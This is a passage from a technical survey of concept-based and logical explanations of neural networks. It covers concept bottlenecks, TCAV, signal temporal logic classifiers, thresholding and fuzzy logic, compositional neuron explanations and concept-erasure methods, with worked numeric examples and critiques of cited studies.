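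They compared the methods by using each to explain how a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, classified 100 questions. They changed the words in order of importance and averaged the model's predictions along the way, so a lower value means the explanation found the words that mattered. LENp scored 0.049, the original method 0.499 and the better of two versions of LIME 0.392. The margin is impressive, but part of it comes from the test's design, since LENp selects words by the same operation that the test measures.

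The survey evidence is more independent, though the survey was small. Jain and colleagues trained a classifier that wrongly associated the word "add" with C# and asked 26 people which word to ignore. With the logical formulas, 22 identified "add", compared with 16 using LIME.

Flipping one word at a time can also leave no explanation. Suppose a model gives the tag "C#" a probability of 0.9 whenever a question contains "C#", ".NET" or both. If both occur, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.9, so LENp discards both. The abductive explanations would be $\{\text{C\#}\}$ and $\{\text{.NET}\}$. The same problem arose with the harbour classifier, where sea and crane could each vary alone but not together.

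Word predicates also ignore order. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" contain the same words, so no formula over single words can tell them apart. An analyst can add "not bad" as a phrase, but then needs a column for every phrase that matters. In a formula, $\neg\text{bad}$ means that the word "bad" is absent, whereas the first review contains the word and denies it. Jain and colleagues did not test models that read words in sequence, so it remains open how well their method explains a Transformer.

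### Questions that a language model answers

The question "Does the reviewer complain about slow service?" avoids most of these problems. The answer is yes for our review and no for "We never waited more than a minute", whatever words the reviewers chose. A language model can propose such questions for a task and then answer them for every text.

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, build a text classifier, the Text Bottleneck Model, on this idea. A language model assigns the concept values, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. Concepts can have more than two values. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), for example, the concept "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown. A logical reasoner can represent this with two predicates,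 "praises the food" and "criticises the food", which are both false if the review doesn't mention food. It then has to rule out both being true, or it will reason about reviews that cannot exist under this scheme.

Asking a large model about every text is expensive. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Text Bottleneck Models need several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited them to 250 texts from each dataset. The paper's method handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts because it doesn't use GPT-4 to label the concepts. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to label the concepts and add important ones to the bottleneck step by step. For hate speech and replies to it, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses simple adjectives as concepts, on the grounds that language models can reliably judge how well an adjective fits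 a text.

The cosine similarity between the vector of a text and the vector of a concept's name can replace an answer about whether the text contains the concept, and it takes less computation. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* to label concepts in N24News, a collection of news articles with photographs, where the task is to predict each article's category. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed concepts that help to distinguish the categories. CLIP scored each photograph against each concept, a sentence transformer (a network that turns whole sentences into vectors) scored the article's abstract, and the sum of the two scores became the concept's reference value. They then trained a CLIP-based bottleneck to predict the concept values and the category together.

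The bottleneck reached 98.1% accuracy, while a CLIP model trained for the same task without concepts reached 98.5%. Using concepts therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but high accuracy is weak evidence that each score measures the concept it is named after. The reference values come from other models, so the bottleneck also learns their mistakes. A score of 0.7 from the photograph and 0.1 from the text gives the same total as 0.4 from each, so the total doesn't show where a concept came from. Some of the accuracy may also come from leakage, which is the main subject of the paper.

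Cosine similarity is also a poor test of whether a text expresses a concept when the text denies something. "We never waited" and "we waited for ages" are about the same topic, so their vectors may both lie close to that of "slow service".

For post-hoc explanation there is a deeper difficulty, even if every answer is correct. The language model reads the review, not the classifier's activations. Imagine that our classifier predicts "negative" whenever the word "waited" occurs and "positive" otherwise, and that we test it on 100 reviews:

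| Reviews | Contains "waited" (classifier predicts "negative") | Complains about slow service (language model's answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 47 | no | no |

The rule "negative if the reviewer complains about slow service" agrees with the classifier on 95 of the 100 reviews. But the classifier doesn't represent service or complaints, and it will still label reviews negative when happy customers write that they never waited.

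This objection does not apply to a Text Bottleneck Model, because its prediction comes from the answers, but it is a new classifier. To explain an existing classifier, one can still use the language model to label examples. Its answers divide the reviews into complaints and non-complaints, the two sets TCAV needs to compute a concept vector. TCAV then computes the concept score from the classifier being explained.

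### Directions in the hidden states

Lee and colleagues describe a study that used such vectors to test whether abusive-language classifiers respond to implicit abuse. The study averaged the activation vectors of the concept's examples instead of training a linear classifier, because the result of training varies with the choice of random counterexamples.

Scoring texts by their dot product with a concept's average activation vector can mislead when all texts share a large component. Suppose every text's activation vector has 10 in the first coordinate, and the second is 1 for complaints about waiting and 0 for other texts. The complaints' average vector is $(10,1)$. Its dot product is 101 with a complaint and 100 with any other text, so the concept appears strongly present in every text. Subtracting the other texts' average, $(10,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$, which scores complaints 1 and other texts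 0.

The analyst can also fit a sparse autoencoder to the Transformer's hidden states, as for images. Since each word has its own activation vector, each feature now has one value per word. If a feature has the value 2.6 at "waited" in our 13-word review and 0 at every other word, its average is 0.2. In a review ten times as long with the same complaint, the average would be 0.02. The maximum is 2.6 in both cases, and a predicate based on it means "this feature is active somewhere in the text".

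Hidden states have an advantage over word lists because the Transformer has already combined each word with its context. The vector for "bad" after "not" can differ from the vector for "bad" alone, so a direction may separate the two uses. However, the direction has no name. Lee and colleagues report a way to name a single unit in a text network. Their method splits the sentences that activate the unit most strongly into phrases, repeats each phrase until it fills a sentence of fixed length, and measures the unit's average activation. Repetition makes phrases of different lengths comparable, but it removes the context in which the unit normally responds.

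As with images, the head may not use the direction even if it has a good name. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) therefore trains a different prediction path. It attaches small modules to several layers of a Transformer. Each module turns the word vectors into a few concept activations, and the head receives only summaries of these. Training uses no concept labels. Afterwards, the researchers collect the phrases that go with each concept, a language model proposes a name, and a second step checks the name against the phrases.

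To test whether the head relies on the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues remove those that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. They find clear differences, but the comparison is lenient because the first group is chosen for its support. They acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that each dimension is a clean concept. Their model's accuracy is close to an ordinary Transformer's on toxic comments but lower on a task with many fine-grained emotions, especially for the rare ones.

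### Measurements and recurring shapes in signals

A signal such as an electrocardiogram has no words, but experts have names for many of its properties, such as the heart rate or the width of a beat. A program can often compute these measurements from the recording, so nobody has to label examples by hand. To find out whether a network represents a measurement $m$, the analyst fits a linear probe to the activation vectors:

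$$m(x)\approx w\cdot a(x)+b$$

If the probe predicts $m$ well on new recordings, $w$ can serve as a concept vector. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers similarly use probes on text to test whether a model's sentence vectors encode properties such as length or tense. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) cites a version of TCAV for time series that uses human-defined concepts.

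The value measured from a recording can differ from the value a probe predicts from the network's activation vector. Suppose a beat counts as wide at 120 milliseconds or more, and a program measures 130 while the probe outputs 112. The beat in the recording is then wide, but the probe's output suggests that the network doesn't represent it as wide. An explanation of the network should use the probe's value, but a doctor who reads it will assume it uses the measured one.

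Without expert measurements, an analyst can look for recurring shapes by cutting the recordings into short windows, grouping similar windows and inspecting each group to name it. Ferfoglia and colleagues mention earlier work that clusters raw time series in this way and can add expert knowledge. Clusters of raw signals describe the data and do not depend on the classifier being explained. To connect the clusters to a network, the analyst would group the windows by their activation vectors, as ACE does with image segments.

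Raw windows are also hard to compare because the same shape can start at different times. Take a spike $(0,0,5,0)$ and the same spike one step earlier, $(0,5,0,0)$. The ordinary distance between them is $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.1$, while the distance from either one to a flat line is only 5. A clustering method that uses this distance is therefore more likely to group a beat with a flat line than with an identical beat that starts at a different time. Dynamic time warping, a distance that allows time to be stretched or compressed, gives 0 for the two spikes. However, it also gives 0 for $(0,5,0)$ and $(0,5,5,5,0)$, so it cannot distinguish a narrow beat from a wide one. A hull in a photograph can be larger or further to the left and still be a hull, but a change of duration in a signal may be what a doctor is looking for.

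### Formulas about time

Signal temporal logic can state order and duration explicitly. It begins with comparisons such as $x>100$ and adds operators for time. $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ always holds between times $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ that it holds at least once. A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. Ferfoglia and colleagues give the example of a room that reaches 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stays above 22 degrees for an hour:

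$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\big(\tau\geq 25\wedge\mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\,\tau\geq 22\big)$$

Each formula also has a robustness, a number that measures how far the signal is from changing whether the formula is true. The robustness of $x>100$ at one moment is $x-100$. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "at least once" takes the maximum over time, "and" takes the minimum of its parts' robustness values, and negation reverses the sign.

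For the heart-rate readings 104, 110, 103, 108 and 112, the formula "the heart rate always stays above 100" has the robustness

$$\min(4,10,3,8,12)=3$$

The formula is true with a margin of 3 beats per minute, so it would stay true if every reading were lower by any amount less than 3. The next table compares these readings with the same five numbers in another order: 108, 103, 110, 104, 112.

| Formula | Meaning | First order | Second order |
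|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(x>100)$ | always above 100 | 3 | 3 |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}(x>110)$ | above 110 at least once | 2 | 2 |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}(x>105)$ | above 105 for two readings in a row | 3 | −1 |

A single "always" or "at least once" over the whole recording gives the same result whatever the order of the readings, but the third formula depends on their order. In the first order, the final pair, 108 and 112, stays above 105 with a margin of 3. In the second, every pair includes a reading of 103 or 104, so the formula is false.

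Robustness is a concept score with a meaningful zero point, unlike most scores from activation vectors. A positive value means the formula is true, and a negative value means it is false. Sources disagree only about a value of exactly zero, which Ferfoglia and colleagues count as true and *Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks* (2024) counts as false. *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (2019) points out that a small positive value is fragile because a tiny disturbance of the signal can make the formula false.

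Taking the minimum makes the score sensitive to single errors. If an electrode slips and one of the five readings becomes 0, the robustness drops from 3 to −100, although the patient's condition is unchanged. The score also depends on the units. If the heart rate exceeds its limit by 3 beats per minute and the body temperature exceeds its limit by 0.5 degrees, the conjunction has a robustness of 0.5 only because degrees are the larger unit here. One has to rescale the signals before comparing their margins.

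### Do these formulas explain a network or replace it?

Most classifiers built from signal temporal logic make predictions themselves rather than explain an existing network. For example, *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) trains a network whose structure is itself a formula, and *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) learns decision trees of formulas.

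Ferfoglia and colleagues' classifier, STELLE, also predicts the class itself, but it uses formulas as concepts. A program generates random formulas of limited length and keeps those whose robustness varies across a fixed set of signals differently from that of the formulas already chosen. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025), an earlier version of the work, uses the formula's robustness on the input as the concept score. STELLE instead combines the formula's robustness on many reference signals, weighting each signal according to its distance from the input.

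STELLE then multiplies these scores by a measure of how unusual the input's robustness would be in another class. If the robustness is 3 and the other class has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, the measure is $|3-(-5)|/2=4$. A neural network predicts the class from the products. To explain a prediction, STELLE selects the most influential formulas, simplifies them and joins them with "and". For one recording of a hand gesture, the explanation was $\mathbf{F}_{[30,40]}(x_1\geq 2.156)$, meaning that the second channel is at least 2.156 at some point between times 30 and 40.

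STELLE's accuracy averaged 0.64 on ten datasets, compared with 0.79 for one competitor and 0.72 for a simple method that copies the label of the nearest training example under dynamic time warping. Ferfoglia and colleagues see no substantial loss compared with black-box methods, which is a generous reading of these results. On the only electrocardiogram dataset, which has three classes and 15 test recordings, STELLE scored 0.33, about what random guessing would average. The other methods averaged 0.31 on that dataset.

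STELLE's explanations are less closely tied to its classifier than their logical form suggests. After the classifier has made its prediction, STELLE adjusts the thresholds in the selected formulas and may negate them, so that they separate the recording better from other classes. The formula the user reads can therefore differ from the one the classifier scored. On the three datasets where Ferfoglia and colleagues examined the explanations, each formula separated its recording from all training recordings of other classes, but this does not guarantee the same separation on new signals.

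To explain a whole class, STELLE joins such formulas with "or". For this step, Ferfoglia and colleagues use the true labels of the training data instead of the model's predictions, to avoid the model's biases. This makes sense for learning about gestures or seizures, but someone auditing the classifier needs to see those biases. The class formulas can also be long. They averaged about 9 symbols for the hand gestures and 102 for the epilepsy dataset, and few people will read a formula that long as an explanation.

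Formulas could still help to explain an existing network. One option is to train a formula-based classifier on the network's predictions instead of the true labels, then measure its fidelity as a surrogate for the network. Another is to compute the robustness of "always above 100" for many recordings and fit a linear probe that predicts it from the network's activation vectors at one layer. If the probe fails, that layer probably has no linear direction for this concept. If it succeeds, the formula names a concept whose score can be computed from the network's activations.

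## How does a concept score become true or false?

A predicate usually counts as true when its concept score reaches a threshold. To see what this step loses, suppose the harbour classifier's head receives hull, sea and crane scores $h$, $s$ and $c$ between 0 and 1 and predicts "ship" when $3h+2s+c\geq 4$. The class rule is still $H\wedge(S\vee C)$, but each predicate now depends on a score and a threshold.

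| Photograph | h | s | c | 3h + 2s + c | Head | Rule at 0.5 | Rule at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.3 | ship | ship | not ship |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.0 | not ship | ship | not ship |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 4.2 | ship | ship | not ship |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.2 | ship | ship | not ship |

At a threshold of 0.5, the rule matches the head's output on photograph A but not on B, where hull and sea score just above 0.5 but count as fully present. At 0.8, hull becomes false in A, and the mismatch occurs there instead.

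A threshold of 0.65 would get A and B right but C and D wrong. Even with a separate threshold for each concept, the rule accepts C only if the hull threshold is at most 0.6, and it accepts D, which has no crane, only if the sea threshold is at most 0.6. With those thresholds it also wrongly accepts B, so no choice of thresholds makes this rule match the head on all four photographs.

A high threshold has the advantage that $\{H,S\}$ can guarantee "ship" for the graded head too. If hull and sea both score at least 0.8, the sum is at least $2.4+1.6=4$, whereas a threshold of 0.5 guarantees only 2.5. But at 0.8 the rule misses A, C and D. $\{H,C\}$ guarantees "ship" for the graded head only if both thresholds are 1.

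### Where to put the threshold

A fixed threshold such as 0.5 is reasonable if the score behaves like a probability. It makes little sense for a matrix factor, whose scale is arbitrary, so many researchers use quantiles. For example, the predicate might be true for the top 0.5% of a unit's activations over a dataset. Doubling every score doesn't change which activations are in the top 0.5%, because the ranking stays the same.

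A quantile threshold fixes in advance how often the predicate is true. If 400 of 1,000 harbour photographs show a hull, a top-5% threshold marks only 50 photographs, even if the scores are perfect. It also marks 50 of 1,000 desert photographs, even if none of them shows a hull. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses the highest scores more carefully, by testing whether a Transformer's most strongly activated word or image-patch vectors are reliable evidence that a concept is present somewhere in the input. Each concept has its own threshold, which the analyst either tunes or sets to a fixed share of the highest scores.

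With labelled examples, one can choose the threshold that best reproduces the labels. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached small concept classifiers to two trained object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet, to mark the pixels that show body parts. They compared the marked pixels with the labelled ones using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For ankles in Mask R-CNN, the IoU was 0.13 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.21 at a threshold tuned on separate images.

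Such a threshold shows where people would separate ankle from not-ankle, but the head need not use that threshold or any other. In the harbour classifier, for example, raising the hull score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds exactly as much to the sum as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores of two concepts instead of using a threshold. Its basic predicate is true if one concept scores higher than another, so one can require that "wheels" scores higher than "ears" whenever a model predicts "truck". An image "has" a concept if that concept scores higher than every other concept on a list. If the list contained all concepts, no image could have both a hull and sea, since each would have to score higher than the other. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually restrict the list to concepts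 that are irrelevant to the image. However, an image with a hull score of only 0.02 then counts as having a hull if the listed concepts, say "antlers" and "violin", score 0.01.

### Keeping degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic lets a statement have any truth value from 0 to 1, so the score can serve as the truth value without a threshold. There are several ways to define the connectives, and Schwalbe and colleagues compare the three standard ones:

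| | not a | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $1-a$ | $\min(a,b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ |
| Product | $1-a$ | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $1-a$ | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | $\min(1,\,a+b)$ |

If all values are 0 or 1, every row gives ordinary logic, but the rows can differ for values in between. For photograph A, the ship rule $H\wedge(S\vee C)$ has the truth value 0.7 under Gödel and Łukasiewicz and 0.66 under product. For photograph B, it is 0.6 under Gödel, 0.36 under product and 0.2 under Łukasiewicz. If we predict "ship" when the truth value is at least 0.5, Gödel therefore gets B wrong, while product and Łukasiewicz get photographs B, C and D right.

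That is an improvement, but the fuzzy rule still doesn't always give the same result as the head. If we remove the crane from photograph C, the scores become $(0.6,\,1,\,0)$, the sum drops from 4.2 to 3.8, and the head now rejects the photograph. The rule's truth value stays at 0.6 under all three definitions, because a sea score of 1 already makes $S\vee C$ fully true. Since the photographs with and without the crane have the same truth value, no final cut-off can separate them.

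The choice of definition also matters more as formulas get longer. A conjunction of ten conditions, each true to degree 0.9, has a truth value of 0.9 under Gödel logic, 0.35 under product logic and 0 under Łukasiewicz logic. These values are only meaningful if the scores are calibrated, so that about 70% of the pixels with an arm score of 0.7 really show an arm. Graded scores can also carry information that is not part of the concept, which is a problem for concept bottleneck models.

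Schwalbe and colleagues used fuzzy logic to check whether the two detectors' outputs satisfy the rule that body parts belong to a person. For each pixel, $a$ is the truth value of "this is a body part", taken from the concept classifiers, and $b$ is the truth value of "this is part of a person", taken from the detector's output. The rule "if body part, then person" becomes $\neg a\vee b$. The alarm is the negation of this rule, which equals $a(1-b)$ under product logic. If a pixel scores 0.8 for arm and 0.1 for person, the alarm is 0.72, which suggests that the detector missed a person whose arm is detectable in its activations.

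They compared the alarms with people the detectors had missed. With the alarm threshold left at 0.5, fuzzy logic flagged faulty images clearly better than Boolean logic. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty images found, rose from 0.15 to 0.28 for Mask R-CNN and from 0.42 to 0.56 for EfficientDet. With the best threshold for each variant, the scores were almost equal, at 0.455 against 0.462 for Mask R-CNN and 0.749 against 0.752 for EfficientDet. So fuzzy logic seems to help mainly when there is no data for tuning the threshold.

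The monitor is only modestly good at detecting errors in whole images. It gives a randomly chosen faulty image a higher alarm than a sound one about 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 69% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% for guessing. For single pixels, the figures are 83% and 84%. The weak concept classifiers probably account for part of the modest image-level performance. Schwalbe and colleagues also caution that breaking the rule does not always mean that the detector has made an error.

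### Three meanings of "absent"

Depending on how the analyst defines the predicate, the formula $\neg C$ ("there is no crane") can mean that the crane score is low, that it is negative, or that someone has erased the crane concept from the activation vector.

Suppose a head adds $-2$ times the "countryside" score to its score for "ship". This term adds nothing to the ship score of a photograph with a countryside score of 0, but adds 0.6 for a photograph with a countryside score of $-0.3$. With a threshold of 0.5, countryside counts as absent from both. Erasing the concept from the second photograph sets its countryside score to 0 and removes the 0.6, which may change the prediction even though countryside counts as absent both before and after the edit.

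Canizales and colleagues face this situation because their concept scores are cosines, which can be negative. In their definitions, 1 means that a concept keeps its original score, whether positive or negative, and 0 means that the concept has been erased. They therefore print the score's sign next to each concept. One contrastive explanation for ship images contains Bay(+) and Countryside(−), and erasing both changes the prediction. Without the sign, a reader would think the model had detected countryside in the picture. The definition also covers only removal, so it cannot express what would happen if someone added a crane to a photograph that has none.

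It also matters where in the network the analyst reads the score. A ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. As Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) note in *What is Missing?*, strong evidence against a concept then looks the same as no evidence at all. Fuzzy negation turns both into $1-0=1$, so "not" the concept is fully true in either case.

### What does a thresholded unit express?

The concepts so far came with names. An analyst can instead start with a single unit of a network, choose a threshold for its activation, and then look for a statement that is true wherever the activation is above that threshold. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for this statement among logical formulas.

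For an image network, a unit's mask marks the pixels where its activation is in its top 0.5%. A dataset with hand-drawn labels provides a similar mask for each concept, such as "water" or "blue". The search starts with single concepts and ranks them by the intersection over union (IoU) of their masks with the unit's mask. It keeps the ten best, extends each with another concept using "and", "or" and "not", and again keeps the ten best formulas. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

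Suppose a unit is active at 10 pixels, and "water" covers 20 pixels, including 8 of those 10. The IoU is $8/22\approx 0.36$. If "water and not blue" covers 9 pixels, including the same 8, the IoU rises to $8/11\approx 0.73$, so the search ranks the longer formula higher. IoU is a better measure here than recall, the share of the unit's active inputs that the concept covers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that for a unit active only for pets, "animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, but only "pet" has perfect IoU.

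Mu and Andreas applied the method to 512 units of a network that recognises scenes. The single concept that best matched one unit was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

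The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, an increase of 68% from a very low base. If a unit and its formula each mark 100 pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means they share only about 18. Replacing "unit 106 is above its threshold" with the formula in a logical explanation therefore produces a different statement, which will often be false where the original is true.

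The study's language model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A unit in this model counts as active when its value is above zero, and the concepts are mostly words and parts of speech. Some short formulas fit their units much better than those for the image network do. For one unit, a formula built around "the second sentence contains *nobody*" has an IoU of 0.465.

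A unit can fit a concept well without helping the model to be right. The image network was more accurate on inputs that activated units with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31), but the language model was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60), probably because a unit that a few words can describe is a crude shortcut for a task that requires understanding both sentences.

### Better formulas, and other thresholds

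The search for formulas can miss the best one because it discards most candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an algorithm that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU, up to a fixed length. The older search missed this formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. For those units, the new algorithm raised the average IoU only slightly, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet. The proof concerns only overlap with one labelled dataset, so the best formula may still describe the unit poorly.

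Several formulas can have the same IoU. One unit had the explanation "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", and La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which scored the same. The two formulas give different results for a ball pit in a dining room, but the dataset contains no such image.

The threshold affects the result more than the search does. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. But the formulas for the lowest range were mostly lists of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of formula in every range. A high IoU can come from concepts that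 cover most of the picture. Across all ranges, about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts, although this too was judged by hand.

The source of the labels also affects which concepts appear in an explanation. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the hand-drawn masks with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any concept name. The overall fit was about as good, but in the highest activation range only 56% of the concepts in the formulas matched between the two sources. Some of the differences are otherwise harmless, such as "CD player" versus "video player", but a logical reasoner treats these as two different predicates.

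### Overlap is not use

All these scores measure where a unit is active, but not how the network uses that activity. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof, but they used them to predict errors. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model switched its answer to "contradiction", as they had predicted from the formula for the *nobody* unit. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made the image network predict "clean room". These are selected examples, so they show that some formulas identify something the model uses, but not how many do.

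*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking a unit's highest activations changes predictions about as much as masking lower ranges. This is evidence that the network also uses activations below the usual threshold. A predicate that is true only for the top 0.5% of activations leaves those lower ones out.

"Not" needs the most caution. In "water and not blue", it means that the unit's active pixels rarely overlap with blue ones in the dataset. This could be because blue suppresses the unit, or because the unit responds to something that tends to occur in brown rivers. Hesse and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which a unit encodes the absence of a concept only if adding that concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can arise when the concept has a negative weight and another input has a positive one. Testing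 whether "not blue" is true in this sense requires turning the water blue and measuring the unit again.

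## Which concepts suffice for one prediction, and which would change it?

To find out which concepts the head uses, Canizales and colleagues erase some of them from an image's activation vector and see whether the prediction changes. For a list of $n$ concepts, a vector $b=(b_1,\dots,b_n)$ records which ones they keep ($b_j=1$) and which they erase ($b_j=0$). For an image with activation vector $z$ and prediction $k$, a set $X$ of concepts is sufficient if

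$$\forall b:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j\in X} b_j=1\Big)\rightarrow M^{\text{head}}(\mathrm{erase}(z,b))=k$$

and a set $Y$ can change the prediction if

$$\exists b:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j\notin Y} b_j=1\Big)\wedge M^{\text{head}}(\mathrm{erase}(z,b))\neq k$$

As before, the abductive and contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of each kind.

A free concept can only keep its score or be erased, whereas a free feature in a table can take any value in its column. If $\{H,S\}$ is sufficient for a harbour photograph, erasing any combination of the other listed concepts leaves the prediction unchanged. Another photograph with a hull and sea has different scores, so it needs its own check.

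### Three ways to erase a concept

Removing "sea" from an activation vector should leave "hull" unchanged, which is difficult when the two concepts' directions overlap. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods for removing a concept. Each edits the vector in CLIP's space. A second learned linear map then takes the edited vector back to the model's own space for the head.

Orthogonal erasure is their own proposal. It looks for the vector $r$ closest to $z$ that has a score of zero for every erased concept and unchanged scores for the others. Let the concept vectors $d_1,\dots,d_n$ be the columns of a matrix $D$, and let $t_j$ be 0 if concept $j$ is to go and $d_j\cdot z$ otherwise. The problem is then

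$$\min_r\ \tfrac12\lVert r-z\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad D^{\top}r=t$$

With a vector $\lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, setting the derivative to zero gives $r=z-D\lambda$. Putting this into the constraint gives $G\lambda=D^{\top}z-t$, where $G=D^{\top}D$ holds the overlaps between the concept vectors. The solution is

$$r=z-D\,G^{+}(D^{\top}z-t)$$

where $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if no concept vector is a combination of the others.

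For example, let $d_{\text{sea}}=(1,0)$, $d_{\text{hull}}=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $z=(2,1)$, so that both concepts score 2. Subtracting the sea component leaves $(0,1)$, and the hull score drops to 0.8. Orthogonal erasure returns $(0,\,2.5)$, which scores 0 for sea and still 2 for hull. It moves the vector further than subtraction does, and the distance grows quickly as the concepts become more alike. With an overlap of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the second coordinate would be about 5.1, and the head may not have been trained on any such vector. Orthogonal erasure preserves dot products, whereas Canizales and colleagues define concept strength as a cosine. The hull's cosine falls from 0.89 to 0.80 here because the vector has become longer.

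SPLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues developed for CLIP, writes the vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, with no negative weights. To erase a concept, it sets that concept's weight to zero and adds up the rest. The sum also loses anything the listed concepts don't capture, even if the analyst erases nothing. For example, the real head gives the earlier hazy photograph, with a hull and sea but no crane, a score of 3. If haze is not on the list, SPLiCE rebuilds the vector without it, the score rises to 5, and the prediction switches to "ship" before any erasure.

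LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues, uses training images labelled as having or lacking the concept. It computes the smallest affine change to the activation vectors that gives them zero covariance with the label, so no linear classifier can then detect the concept. This guarantee applies to a collection of images, and the concept's score on a single image may not be exactly zero. LEACE must also compute a new transformation for every set of concepts, which makes it slow when a search tries thousands of sets.

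Canizales and colleagues tested the mapping to CLIP and back with separate concept vectors that they trained on labelled images. On pictures with wheels, erasing "wheels" lowered the model's own wheel score from 0.92 to only 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered it to 0.84, so much of the drop probably comes from the mapping itself. For VGG19, the mapping alone cut the score for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. An edit that changes the prediction shows that the head depends on something the edit removed, but these figures make it doubtful that the edit removed all of the named concept and nothing else.

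### The monotonicity shortcut

A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every combination of the concepts outside it. With 300 concepts and a candidate set of ten, there are $2^{290}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if it gives the original prediction for some edited vector, restoring another erased concept never changes that prediction.

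Under this assumption, one forward pass is enough to check each candidate. The test for a sufficient set $X$ erases every concept outside $X$ and runs the head. If the prediction is still $k$, then $X$ suffices, because every other combination that keeps $X$ can be reached by restoring concepts, which never changes the prediction from $k$. The test for a contrastive candidate $Y$ erases all of $Y$ and keeps the rest. If the prediction is still $k$, then erasing only part of $Y$ can't change it either, because that amounts to restoring some of the erased concepts.

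The harbour classifier is monotonic because all its weights are positive. If we add a predicate $R$ ("a road is present") with weight $-2$, the classifier predicts "ship" when $3H+2S+C-2R$ is at least 4. A photograph in which all four predicates are true scores exactly 4, so the classifier predicts "ship".

| Set to keep | Score with everything else erased | Score with road kept as well |
|---|---|---|
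| $\{H,S\}$ | 5, ship | 3, not ship |
| $\{H,C\}$ | 4, ship | 2, not ship |
| $\{H,S,C\}$ | 6, ship | 4, ship |

The quick check accepts $\{H,S\}$ and $\{H,C\}$, the same two explanations as before the road was added. Neither is sufficient, because keeping the road changes the prediction. The quick check accepts them because it erases the road, the only evidence against "ship", along with everything else. The only abductive explanation is $\{H,S,C\}$.

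A real photograph usually contains some evidence against the predicted class, so one should expect violations. For a linear head, though, the assumption isn't needed. If concept $j$ adds $w_j$ to the score when kept, the lowest score that any combination can reach while $X$ is fixed is

$$\sum_{j\in X}w_j+\sum_{j\notin X}\min(0,\,w_j)$$

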